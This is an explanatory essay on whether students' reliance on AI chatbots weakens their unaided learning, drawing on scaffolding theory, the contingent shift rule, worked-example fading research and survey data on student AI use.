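# Scaffolding and Fading in AI-Assisted Learning: Does Reliance on AI Help Weaken Students' Thinking?

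## AI help in study and the abilities it might weaken

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT explain concepts, solve exercises and draft essays on request, and most teenagers and university students in rich countries now use them for schoolwork. A good teacher gives less help as the learner improves, which education researchers call scaffolding and fading, but a chatbot will keep giving full solutions whenever a student asks. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers have been studying whether students who learn with this kind of help become less able to work without it.

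A student might be asked for the chance of drawing two red balls in a row, without replacement, from a bag of five red balls and three blue ones. She multiplies 5/8 by 5/8, but her result doesn't match the answer key, so she pastes the exercise into a chatbot. It gives her a full solution: the chance is 5/8 for the first draw and 4/7 for the second, because one red ball has gone, which makes 5/14 for the two together. She writes this down and earns full marks. A week later, in an exam with no chatbot, she has to find the chance that two light bulbs taken from a box of ten both work, given that seven of the ten do. The method is the same (7/10 times 6/9, which is 7/15), but the question has no coloured balls to remind her of it.

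Her homework mark measures assisted performance, what she and the chatbot produced together, while her exam mark measures unaided performance, what she can do without AI. The homework mark would have been the same whether she understood why 5/8 became 4/7 or copied the line without reading it, so it is close to useless as evidence of learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) centres on the difference between producing better work with AI and gaining lasting knowledge, which may or may not follow. Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu make a similar distinction between offices and classrooms in Microsoft's evidence review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025). An employer wants the memo, so a tool that produces it faster is useful, but the teacher set the exercise about the balls so that the student would do the working, not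 because anyone needed the answer.

### Four outcomes that can move separately

Complaints that AI "weakens thinking" conflate four things that researchers measure differently. The simplest is unaided performance, which a test score measures. The other three need more explanation.

Metacognition means monitoring one's own understanding and using it to guide study, for example by planning, checking and seeking help. Its easiest part to measure is calibration, which is how closely a person's judgement of their own performance matches their actual performance. Suppose a student would score 55 out of 100 on an exam whether or not she studied with a chatbot. Without the chatbot she would have expected about 55, but after a term of seeing its tidy solutions she expects 80. Her unaided performance is the same, but her calibration is 25 points worse, and she will probably stop revising too early.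 She might instead score lower than before but know exactly which step she can't do, and therefore what to practise.

Critical thinking is analysing and evaluating claims, evidence and arguments before accepting them. If the chatbot had made the same mistake as the student and multiplied 5/8 by 5/8, a student thinking critically would have asked why the bag still held eight balls. This habit is separate from the ability to do the sum, so a student can solve every two-draw problem on the exam and still accept whatever a chatbot tells her about the causes of a war. Critical thinking is also harder to test than probability, and researchers often rely on asking students about it. Microsoft's review describes a pooled analysis of 69 experiments with ChatGPT, in which Deng and colleagues found a large positive effect on learning overall. They urged caution, partly because the measures of higher-order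 thinking were students' own reports.

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular kind of task. A student who gets ten exercises in a row right with a chatbot's help may come to believe she is good at probability, even though her exam mark hasn't changed. The chatbot's fluent solutions may instead make her feel slow, even as she improves. Walker and Vorvoreanu cite research in which some students gained confidence and others lost it when they compared their own abilities with an AI's output. Their review discusses overconfidence as part of self-efficacy, which is common but obscures a useful distinction. Overconfidence is a gap between belief and performance, so it belongs with calibration. High self-efficacy is not a metacognitive problem if the student can in fact solve the exercises.

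*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of support for university students learning algorithms. Generative AI increased students' confidence in their learning compared with one of the alternatives, but it produced the worst quiz results of the three. The AI could therefore be called a success or a failure depending on which measure is quoted. The paper interprets the mismatch as a possible failure of metacognition. However, after trying all three, participants tended to prefer that alternative to the AI for most aspects of the task, so their confidence had not misled them completely.

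### Learning less and losing a skill

Most studies of students test whether those who practised with AI learned less than those who practised without it. The verb "erode", used constantly in this debate, implies instead that students are losing an ability they once had.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between learning less and losing an ability. Two groups of students both average 40 on a test in September. By December, the group without AI averages 60 and the group with AI averages 50. The AI group has learned less, but it has not lost ability, since its average rose by ten points. Evidence of loss would be students who could already score 60 falling to 50 after some months of relying on AI, while similar students without AI stayed at 60.

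Medical educators call the two cases *deskilling* and *never-skilling*. Deskilling is the erosion of a skill a person already has, and never-skilling is the failure to develop one because AI did the mental work that would have built it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing these terms together with *mis-skilling*, the learning of a distorted skill from wrong AI output. If the student had picked up 5/8 times 5/8 from a chatbot's wrong answer, that would be mis-skilling. *AI In Dental Education* describes deskilling as a threat to experienced clinicians after prolonged reliance and never-skilling as a threat to trainees. A student learning probability for the first time is in the same position as a trainee.

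The best-known evidence of actual skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When working without the AI, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. An earlier randomized trial also found that this class of AI did not improve detection, which makes it harder to argue that doctors benefited from the AI and then came to depend on it. Automation had a similar effect in aviation earlier, leaving pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakening their ability to keep track of the situation,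 diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

None of this transfers directly to a classroom. Medicine has one contested sign that professionals lose skills and, according to *AI as Teammate* (2026), no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in clinical trainees. By contrast, many studies of students compare how much they learned, but few follow a skill they had already mastered. *AI as Teammate* also conjectures that never-skilling is harder to see than losing a skill. That seems right, because a doctor whose detection rate drops has an earlier rate to compare it with, while a student who never learned conditional probability has no earlier performance to compare.

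### How many students use AI, and for what

The broadest recent figures come from PISA, the survey and test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that in the 2025 round, on average across member countries, 14% of students never or almost never used chatbots for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire, and about one in five used them almost daily. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% used them at least weekly "to help me learn". That vague purpose was the most common, ahead of preliminary research on a new topic, drafting written assignments and summarising set texts.

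*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of these, 54% said they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and 10% said they did all or most of it with that help. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025 and found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier.

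University students most often report using AI for explanations. In the UK poll, 61% had asked it to explain concepts, and Dartmouth College (2026) found the same figure for explaining difficult concepts in a weighted national sample of 1,003 US college students that September. Only 11% of the US students said they used AI to find answers to problem sets. Of the teenagers whom McClain and colleagues surveyed, 43% had used chatbots for help with solving maths problems, which could mean anything from a hint to a finished solution. A quarter of the UK undergraduates had generated text and edited it before putting it into assessed work. The share who had put AI text directly into an assignment rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026.

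Students have an obvious reason to under-report anything that looks like cheating. In the Dartmouth survey, 8% said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, while 50% thought their peers did. Dartmouth attributes the gap to students misperceiving their peers. That may be part of it, but students may also be more candid about their peers than about themselves. Even if every answer were honest, the student with the bag of balls could tick "explain concepts", because the solution she received included an explanation. For her exam, it matters whether she worked through that solution or skipped the practice (called outsourcing in this research), and a questionnaire about purposes does not record this.

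The students themselves are uneasy, with 84% of the US sample agreeing that using AI for writing can hurt the development of writing skills. School authorities have begun to act on similar worries. In September 2026, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, New York City banned student-facing AI up to eighth grade for the school year, and Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year. New York's rule covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of enrolment, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

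### How to read the evidence

The PISA results also show why comparing AI use with test scores gives only weak evidence of AI's effect on those scores. Fifteen-year-olds who never use AI to summarise, research or draft tend to score higher in science than those who do. But students who are already struggling may turn to chatbots more, and the OECD warns that the pattern may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it. Family background complicates the comparison further, because the non-users tend to come from poorer homes, and poorer students usually score lower.

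Researchers can randomly assign students either to study with AI or to join a control group that studies without it. Diligence, prior knowledge and family income then even out between the groups, apart from luck, so a difference at the end is probably due to the AI. The result also depends heavily on what the control group does instead, because a chatbot may look good compared with no help at all but poor compared with a teacher.

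Studies use different tests, so researchers convert the results to a common scale, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the average. In an invented example, 100 students practise probability with a chatbot and another 100 practise with a textbook, then all take the same exam without AI. The chatbot group averages 60 and the textbook group 64, and the SD of the scores is 16.

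Effect = (60 − 64) / 16 = −0.25 SD

If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot student would rank at about the 40th percentile of the textbook group, where the 50th would mean no difference. The effect size depends on the spread of scores as well as the gap. At a selective university where students' scores are closer together and the SD is 8, the same four-mark gap would be −0.5 SD.

With a hundred students in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.28 SD either way, so this result is compatible with anything from a substantial harm (−0.53) to no harm (+0.03). With a thousand in each group, the margin would shrink to about 0.09 SD, and the same result would leave little doubt that the harm is real.

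The timing and content of the test also matter. Ten minutes after reading the chatbot's solution, the student could probably reproduce 5/14 from memory, so an immediate test would suggest that she had learned something. A test a week or more later shows how much she has retained. Microsoft's review, following the psychologists Soderstrom and Bjork, defines the aim of education as knowledge or skills that are "both durable and flexible". Waiting a week tests whether her knowledge is durable, and switching from balls to light bulbs tests whether it is flexible.

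## The theory of help that is withdrawn as the learner improves

The word *scaffolding* entered psychology in 1976, when David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross used it to describe how an adult helps a small child with a puzzle. In their study, children aged three to five worked one at a time with a tutor. *Scaffolding Analysis* (Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, 2004) describes the task, which was to build a pyramid from 21 blocks whose pegs and holes limited how they fit together. The children were happy to play with the blocks but needed a lot of help to finish the pyramid. After five minutes of free play, the tutor showed the child how pairs of blocks joined and pointed out some important features. The tutor then did as little as possible, stepping in only when the child had trouble or stopped.

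Wood, Bruner and Ross defined scaffolding as a process that lets a novice reach a goal "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". By that definition, help with something the child can already do is not scaffolding, and neither is help that leaves the child stuck. The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists the six things a tutor does, as the psychologist Barbara Rogoff later summarised them:

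1. interest the child in the task;
2. cut the number of steps to what the child can manage;
3. keep the child working towards the goal;
4. mark where the child's attempt differs from the ideal solution;
5. keep frustration and risk under control;
6. demonstrate an idealised version of the act.

Wood (2002), in *The Why?*, recalls mothers who simplified the task just by resting a hand over a block, so that the child would concentrate on something more useful at that moment.

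The child was still building the whole pyramid rather than an easier puzzle. The tutor did the parts that were too hard, and the child gradually took them over. Sherin and colleagues find the same pattern in other early studies, including one of girls in Chiapas, Mexico, who learned to weave by weaving in the presence of experts. This approach differs from *shaping*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's method, in which the learner goes through a series of approximations to the final task.

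### The zone of proximal development

Teachers often learn about scaffolding together with the zone of proximal development, an idea from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The zone is the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with help from an adult or more capable classmates. Two pupils might each solve four problems out of ten alone, but with the same hints, one might solve five and the other nine. They would get the same score on an ordinary test. Vygotsky considered the level a child reaches with help more relevant to teaching than the level reached alone, according to *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004).

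The two ideas began separately. *Scaffolding* (2012) places them forty years apart, and Kohn (2019) points out that the 1976 paper does not mention Vygotsky. Bruner knew Vygotsky's work and had written the introduction to a 1962 translation, but the zone became widely known in the West only with *Mind in Society*, a 1978 collection of Vygotsky's essays. By 1985 Bruner was connecting the two ideas himself. In a passage quoted in *"Scaffolding" Learning in the Classroom* (Maybin, Mercer and Stierer, 1992), he describes the tutor as a "vicarious form of consciousness" who stands in until the learner can control the action alone.

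*The early history of the scaffolding metaphor* (Shvarts and Bakker, 2019) traces the metaphor to Vygotsky's own notebooks, though he may have meant something different by it. Smagorinsky (2018) discusses a passage from 1930 about a child learning to walk, and observes that the child uses whatever supports are available and that no adult designs them.

The 1976 account describes how to help but gives little guidance on which tasks to choose. Combining it with the idea of the zone fills that gap. Learners don't need help with tasks below the zone, and the helper ends up doing the work on tasks above it.

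### More help after failure, less after success

Wood spent much of his later career making the vague advice "as little as possible" precise. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls his rule the contingent shift rule. When the learner is in trouble, the tutor helps at once, and gives more help if the trouble continues. When the learner succeeds with help, the tutor gives less the next time. The amount of help is set on a five-level scale, illustrated here with the exercise about drawing two red balls from a bag of five red and three blue.

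| Level | Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General remark | "I'm not sure about that. Have another go." |
| 2 | Specific remark or question | "What is left in the bag after the first draw?" |
| 3 | Specific remark plus pointing | The same question, with a finger on her drawing of the red balls |
| 4 | Choice between next steps | "Is the second fraction 5/7 or 4/7?" |
| 5 | Demonstration | The tutor writes out 5/8 × 4/7 |

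Suppose the student writes 5/8 × 5/8. The tutor starts at level 1 and asks her to try again. She checks her multiplication, finds nothing wrong and leaves her answer unchanged. At level 2, the tutor asks what is left in the bag. She remembers that a ball is gone but not that it was red, so she changes the second fraction to 5/7. The tutor moves up to level 3 and points at the red balls in her drawing. She crosses one out, writes 4/7 and gets 5/14.

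She has succeeded at level 3, so the tutor gives less help on the next exercise, which is to draw two blue balls from the same bag. It offers only a level 2 question about what changes between the draws. She writes 3/8 × 2/7, which is 3/28. On the light bulb exercise, the tutor only tells her to try it. If she gets 7/15, the tutor has no more help to withdraw, and if she struggles, it goes back up to level 2. The chatbot in the original example, by contrast, went straight to level 5.

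Wood warns that the rule is much harder to follow than it sounds. The tutor has to remember how much help the learner needed last time and resist the urge to do the next step for them. Tutors often repeat themselves in more detail, which obscures the message. Timing is harder still, and Wood doesn't think anyone can say in advance how long a particular learner should struggle before getting help.

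In *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, Wood and Wood (1999) describe a computer tutor they built for algebra, which gave hints only when the pupil asked. The program set the level of each hint by how the pupil had responded to the last one. A pupil who made a correct move after a level 3 hint would get level 2 next time, and one who asked again would get level 4. Wood and Wood saw a risk in relying on pupils to ask, because lower-achieving pupils may be less aware that they need help or more reluctant to seek it.

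### What separates scaffolding from other help

Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen (2010), in *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction*, reviewed a decade of research and identified three characteristics of scaffolding. Contingency means adjusting help to what the learner has just shown, as the shift rule does. Fading means gradually withdrawing help as the learner shows they can manage without it. Transfer of responsibility means handing control of the task from helper to learner.

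A tutor can fade help without transferring control to the learner. For example, a tutor might shorten hints from a sentence to a single word but still decide what to do next and whether the answer is right.

Wood describes a case in which control did pass to the learner. Two six-year-olds had to work out whether they had enough money to buy an eraser. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one, so his total was too low. The girl picked up the coin, counted on slowly from ten, and then stepped back while he tried again. He got it right, and the next day he solved a variety of similar tasks on his own. This is only one pair, and the researchers had deliberately chosen children on the verge of the discovery, but the case includes a test of unaided performance, which many accounts of good tutoring leave out.

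Few classrooms meet this standard. Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen observed three social studies teachers at innovative schools for *Patterns of contingent teaching in teacher-student interaction* and saw little contingent teaching. In *Teacher Scaffolding in Small-Group Work*, van de Pol, Volman and colleagues call classroom scaffolding rare. Their model suggests why, since it requires a teacher to diagnose what the student understands, check the diagnosis, give support that fits it, and then check what the student has learned. A teacher with thirty pupils can't do that for each of them on every exercise. Wood himself calls contingent tutoring an ideal that is "almost impossible to achieve in practice".

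The three properties concern how much help to give and when. A 2004 article by Brian Reiser, who co-wrote *Scaffolding Analysis*, describes two ways help can change the task itself. *Structuring* makes a task more manageable by guiding the student through its parts. *Problematizing* makes the student stop and think about something they would otherwise skip. In the probability exercise, a worksheet with two blank fractions and a multiplication sign between them structures the task, while asking whether the bag still holds eight balls problematizes it. The two can conflict, because structuring lowers the difficulty and problematizing raises it. Choosing between them is one form of what researchers call the assistance dilemma, the problem of how much help to give and how much to withhold.

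Pea found Reiser's distinction promising but hard to apply. The same software feature can both simplify a task and draw attention to a difficulty, and a question that puzzles one student may be trivial to another. He also couldn't tell what evidence would show which way a feature had worked. Still, the distinction shows that helping a student doesn't always mean making the work easier. A chatbot's full solution is nearly all structure, since it guides the student through every part and leaves her nothing to puzzle over.

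### Must support always be withdrawn?

Pea, who was a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory in the 1970s, treats fading as part of the definition of scaffolding. When the support is permanent, he calls the arrangement *distributed intelligence*, in which people accomplish something together with their tools and surroundings. He doesn't object to this. Stairs and aeroplanes let people do what they couldn't do unaided, and nobody plans to take them away as their users improve. Similarly, nobody asks scientists to give up the software they use to analyse census data or climate models.

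Pea complained about educational software whose designers called its prompts and menus scaffolds. In the four articles he reviewed, one of which covered dozens of systems, he found no empirical accounts of fading. One program made students label each note on an animal video as an observation or an interpretation, as a scientist would. Pea asked whether they would still make that distinction without the program. He compared the danger to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following subtle cues from its owner.

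Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, had already supplied terms for what Pea was asking about. Effects *with* a technology occur while a person works with it, and effects *of* a technology are the abilities the person keeps when working without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a metronome. Playing the piano more rhythmically while it ticks is an effect *with* the metronome, and keeping better time afterwards is an effect *of* it. Similarly, the student's homework mark shows an effect *with* the chatbot, and only a test without the chatbot can show an effect *of* it. Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds of effect depend on the person's "mindful engagement", so the same tool could give one student a lasting skill and another none.

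There is a serious case for caring mainly about "effects with" a tool, meaning what people can do while using it. Perkins (1993) treats a person and their surroundings as a single thinking system, whose abilities include those of the notebook or computer. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had made a similar argument in 1962, that "amplified" intelligence belongs to the combination of a trained human and their tools. On this view, it makes little sense to test a student without the tools she will always have.

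Pea himself is quite sympathetic to this. He suggests that fading may be "a somewhat Puritanical concept", and asks why anyone should insist on it if the support is reliably available and makes scientific reasoning accessible to more people. He proposes weighing the risk of losing the tool against the effort of learning to do without it. That comparison clearly favours using a calculator over learning to extract square roots by hand.

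A more optimistic article from the World Economic Forum (2021), published before chatbots became common, argues that technology has reduced the need for certain cognitive functions but not people's ability to perform them, and that the harms shown in experiments were temporary. Even if this is right, it gives no reassurance about a student who has never understood conditional probability.

She also needs the idea beyond this one exam, because much of statistics builds on it and she couldn't check a chatbot's working without it. The case for permanent tools is therefore strongest for routine operations whose results the user can check, and weakest for ideas that the rest of a subject depends on.

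The same tool can fall on either side of that line. Sherin and colleagues argue that researchers can call a calculator a scaffold only after specifying the unassisted situation they are comparing it with. For a child learning to multiply, that situation is multiplying by hand, which is the skill the child is there to learn. For a physics student, the calculator is part of how people do physics. A chatbot that writes a spreadsheet formula for a chemistry student may likewise be a permanent tool, but when it does the probability exercise, it takes over the skill the exercise was meant to teach.

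### Why an ordinary chatbot does not fade

An unrestricted chatbot, which answers whatever a student asks, has only one of the three properties, and only in part. It adapts to what she types, for example by using simpler words if she says she is lost. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit scaffolding. But the chatbot adapts to her requests more than to her performance. She got a full demonstration before anyone knew whether a nudge would have been enough. If she then solves two exercises on paper and pastes in a third, she will get another full demonstration.

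Hou and colleagues classify the unrestricted assistant as a design that provides structure but neither increases help after failure nor withdraws it after success. They found that five earlier AI tutors that hold something back, such as the full solution or working code, also lack both features. Each tutor's designers fixed its level of help in advance, so withholding answers does not by itself make a tutor contingent.

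Transfer of responsibility is harder to judge, because from the start the student decides when to ask, what to ask and whether to read the reply. But the chatbot makes the mathematical decisions for as long as she keeps asking for solutions. Pea saw the same problem in earlier software that left students to choose their own support. Students who don't know how to organise their work can hardly know which help to pick, so they need "scaffolds for the scaffolds".

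The most basic obstacle to fading is that a chatbot receives little information about the student. A human tutor sitting with a student can watch her hesitate, cross something out or stare out of the window, but Wood and Wood noted in 1999 that a computer program has access to very little of this. A text chatbot usually has only her messages. Hou and colleagues point out that a student may fix her mistake without replying, or write about something else, and the tutor then has to decide whether that counts as success. If she pastes in the exercise with no attempt of her own, her message contains no evidence of what she could have done.

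Fading also requires a record of what the learner could do last time, and many chatbot conversations start without one. Some chatbots keep notes between conversations, but a note that a student is studying probability does not show which steps she can do alone. Woollaston and colleagues suggest that AI systems with persistent memory and learner profiles could do better, provided they can distinguish finishing a task from mastering it. Finishing a task is poor evidence of mastery when the chatbot did most of the work.

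To withdraw help as the student improves, a chatbot would have to give her less than she asked for, even if it had a perfect record of her progress. Developers generally train chatbots to follow instructions and produce answers that users like, and a student with homework due in the morning would probably prefer the solution. Human tutors are also tempted to give the answer, which is why Wood calls self-inhibition "a fundamental problem in teaching". But a tutor can plan the next month's lessons, whereas an ordinary chatbot has no such plan unless someone supplies it.

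All of this describes default behaviour, which people can change. Hou and colleagues built a tutor called CoMeT that raises and lowers its help using a version of the shift rule. A student can also fade an ordinary chatbot's help herself by attempting the exercise first, asking for one hint, and later doing a similar exercise with the chat closed. This takes discipline and the ability to judge how much help she needs.

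### What the theory predicts

The theory predicts a gap between assisted and unaided performance for a student who depends on a chatbot for explanations. Her homework should improve at once, because the chatbot's demonstrations help her past every difficulty, but her unaided performance should improve more slowly, because she does less of the work herself. The theory is about acquiring abilities, so it gives no particular reason to expect her to lose abilities she has already mastered.

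The theory predicts that a student who gets a full explanation every time will learn less than she would from help that shrinks as she succeeds. Demonstration is still a legitimate form of help in Wood's scheme, and a student who would otherwise have stayed stuck may well learn more from a full explanation than from no help. If she reads an explanation and then solves three new exercises alone, she has in effect withdrawn the help herself, and the disadvantage should be small.

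An ordinary chatbot leaves it entirely to students to ask for help, which should put struggling students at the greatest disadvantage. Wood reports that children who know less tend to be less likely to ask for help when they are in trouble, and less able to use it when they get it. But some children in the early studies made extraordinary progress even with tutoring that was far from contingent, so Wood thinks contingency matters mainly for learners who find the material hard.

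The theory also gives some reason to worry about metacognition. Being responsible for a task includes checking the work, and a student who leaves the checking to a chatbot gets little practice at it. The theory is much less useful for predicting whether she will accept a chatbot's claims about history or how confident she will feel about her mathematics.

An experiment could test the main prediction by randomly assigning students who can't yet do a task to two versions of the same chatbot, one that always explains in full and one that gives less help after each success. If both groups did equally well on a later test without AI, fading would have added nothing. A third version that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, regardless of how the student did, would test contingency separately. If it worked as well as the version that followed the student's performance, the result would not count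 against fading, but the shift rule would look unnecessary.

Under Pea's stricter standard of proof, researchers should show that each learner could not do the task unaided beforehand, that the support raised their performance, and what kind of fading they need to keep performing alone in new situations. Researchers also need to measure the contingency of the help separately from its results. Otherwise, defenders of the theory could explain away any disappointing result by saying that the help had not been contingent enough. In 2010, van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen considered measurement the field's main challenge.

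## Evidence on fading from before chatbots

Researchers tested parts of this theory for more than forty years before chatbots appeared. Few compared help that fades with the same help left in place. They more often compared contingent help with help that followed some other rule, or gradual with sudden withdrawal of help.

### A famous result that failed to replicate

*An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (Wood, Wood and Middleton, 1978) tested the contingent shift rule, under which a tutor gives more help after failure and less after success. The researchers taught 32 young children a construction puzzle in one of four ways, with eight children in each group. One group saw demonstrations, one got only spoken instructions, one got a mixture of the two, and one was taught by the contingent shift rule. The children then tried the puzzle alone, and the contingent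 group did far better than the others.

Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* puts the reported effects at 3.25 to 5.69 SD. Even at the low end, the average child in the contingent group would do better than about 99.9% of the children in another group, and hardly anything in education works that well. With eight children per group, the margin of error is nearly one SD either way, so a few unusually eager children can change the result.

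Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues published the first direct replication, *What it takes to tutor*, in 2025. They preregistered the study, reconstructed the task and randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of teaching. When the children later worked alone, those who had received contingent help did no better than the rest. With about 71 children per group, the margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but not one anywhere near as large as in the original study.

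According to Hendrick, the other three groups scored about the same as their 1978 counterparts. Only the original contingent group stood out, and its eight children attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication, so they may have been keener.

In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit argues that good help depends on timing, dosing and fine-tuning, which a simple rule leaves out. Smit does not conclude that scaffolding is useless, and suspects that many three-year-olds could not stay focused on the task. More exact tutoring might have worked better, but inexact tutoring cannot explain why the effect vanished, because tutors followed their instructions about 69% of the time in the replication and 70% in 1978. Neither experiment compared fading with permanent help, because every child lost the tutor at the same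 point.

Contingent help also had mixed results with older students. In a 2015 classroom experiment, van de Pol, Volman and colleagues followed 30 social studies teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15 through a five-lesson project on the European Union. Some of the teachers had taken a course in contingent teaching. Highly contingent help led to higher achievement when groups worked alone for long stretches, after the researchers adjusted for students' effort. When teachers helped often, less contingent help led to higher achievement and more effort.

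One possible reason is that contingent help begins with questions about what the students understand, and frequent questioning interrupts their work. A group that has just had help has also done little new work for a teacher to diagnose. A chatbot is always available, so it resembles the classrooms with frequent help more than the others.

### Worked examples that lose their steps

The best evidence for fading comes from worked examples, which are exercises printed with their full solutions. Teachers commonly pair a worked example with a similar problem for the student to solve. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, objected that the student then goes from full help to none and back again, however much she has learned. They removed the solution steps one after another until the student was solving whole problems.

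Four exercises on the probability of two draws could lose their steps like this, with the student's answers in brackets:

| Exercise | First draw | Second draw | Both draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red balls from five red and three blue | 5/8 | 4/7 | 5/14 |
| Two black socks from six black and four white | 6/10 | 5/9 | Student (1/3) |
| Two good batteries from four good and two flat | 4/6 | Student (3/5) | Student (2/5) |
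| Two working bulbs from seven working and three broken | Student (7/10) | Student (6/9) | Student (7/15) |

In the second exercise she only has to multiply. In the third she has to realise that the first draw changes what is left, just after reading two solutions that use that idea. If she writes 4/6 again, a teacher can see which step she has misunderstood.

Renkl and his colleagues found that students who studied fading examples did better afterwards than students who studied example-problem pairs. They later found that removing the last step first, as in the table, was better than removing the first step first. The benefit was reliable only for near transfer, meaning new problems with the same structure as the practised ones. In *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003) added prompts that asked students to identify the principle behind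 each step. With the prompts, students also improved on far transfer, which requires using the idea in a less familiar form.

These experiments show that gradually withdrawing help can work better than a stop-start arrangement, but not that students learn badly from full solutions. In Van Gog, Kester and Paas (2011), novices who only studied worked examples did about as well as those who studied example-problem pairs, and both groups did better than novices who only solved problems. A complete solution is therefore a good starting point for a student who is new to a topic, provided she studies it.

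Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, tested whether it matters when support is withdrawn. They compared three versions of a Cognitive Tutor, a program that follows a student's work step by step and offers hints. One version gave students problems to solve from the start, another faded worked examples on a fixed schedule, and the third faded them according to how well each student understood the examples. In a laboratory and a classroom, they found evidence that adaptive fading worked best and problem solving from the start worst. This supports contingent fading much more directly than the 1978 experiment, although hints stayed available in every version.

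### Why guidance stops helping

Cognitive load theory attributes these results to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new things at once. A novice who has to solve a problem spends most of that capacity searching for the next move. A worked example removes the search, so she can attend to why each step follows. Once she knows the method, the explanation is redundant, but she still has to spend effort reading it and matching it to what she already knows. Renkl and Atkinson conclude in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving* that worked examples are better early in learning a skill and solving problems is better later.

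In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (2001), Slava Kalyuga and colleagues report teaching trade apprentices to write control programs for electrical circuits. Apprentices with little experience learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. As they gained experience with further training, that advantage disappeared, and then they learned more from solving problems. The researchers named this pattern the expertise reversal effect.

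The strongest theoretical reason to fade help is that the best amount of guidance falls as the learner improves. The harm in these experiments is slower learning, not the loss of a skill.

### What a large meta-analysis found

Most educational software before chatbots gave help such as prompts, hints and ways of organising an investigation, which guide students more loosely than worked examples do. In *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), Brian Belland and three colleagues pooled 333 results from 144 experiments with such software in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. On average, scaffolding improved cognitive outcomes, such as knowledge and problem solving, by 0.46 SD.

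In *Instructional Scaffolding in STEM Education*, Belland (2017) groups the results by whether the amount of help changed over time. "Adding" means the software increased its help, for example when a student struggled or asked for a hint.

| Change in help | Number of results | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading only | 12 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| Adding only | 62 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
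| Fading and adding | 43 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| No change | 216 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

The differences between the rows are not statistically significant. Belland concludes that fading and adding "made no difference", but the data are too limited to establish that. Only 12 of the 333 results came from help that faded without also increasing. Fading had an advantage of 0.16 SD over constant help, with a 95% range of roughly −0.1 to +0.4 if the two estimates are independent, so it might be quite useful or have no benefit at all. The comparison is also across experiments with different students, subjects and tests, because hardly any researchers randomly assigned students to fading or constant help within the same program.

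Students whose help never changed (bottom row) still gained nearly half an SD, which suggests that permanent help does not always prevent learning. But these programs typically guided students through a problem that they had to work on themselves, so the result does not apply to a chatbot that supplies the finished solution.

Researchers often blame disappointing results on fixed schedules, under which software withdraws its help after a set time whether or not the student is ready, but the evidence is mixed. Belland, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, coded 35 studies and found that help adapted to performance did better than help that faded on a fixed schedule. Belland, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education*, advised designers against fixed fading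 after finding larger effects in studies with no fading. In the full analysis, however, changes on a fixed schedule had the highest average effect, at 0.62 SD, against 0.47 for changes based on performance. That difference was not significant either, and the first figure rests on 13 results, too few to settle whether fixed schedules are to blame.

Weak diagnosis is a better explanation. *Fading distributed scaffolds* describes worksheets and software prompts as support for difficulties that their designers often anticipated. A prompt written in advance doesn't show whether a particular student still needs it. The experiments in Belland's analysis mostly used open-ended problems, where it is hard to tell a student who has mastered the reasoning from one who has only filled in the boxes. A missing step in a probability exercise has a right answer, so a program can check it immediately. This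 may be why fading looks better in research on worked examples.

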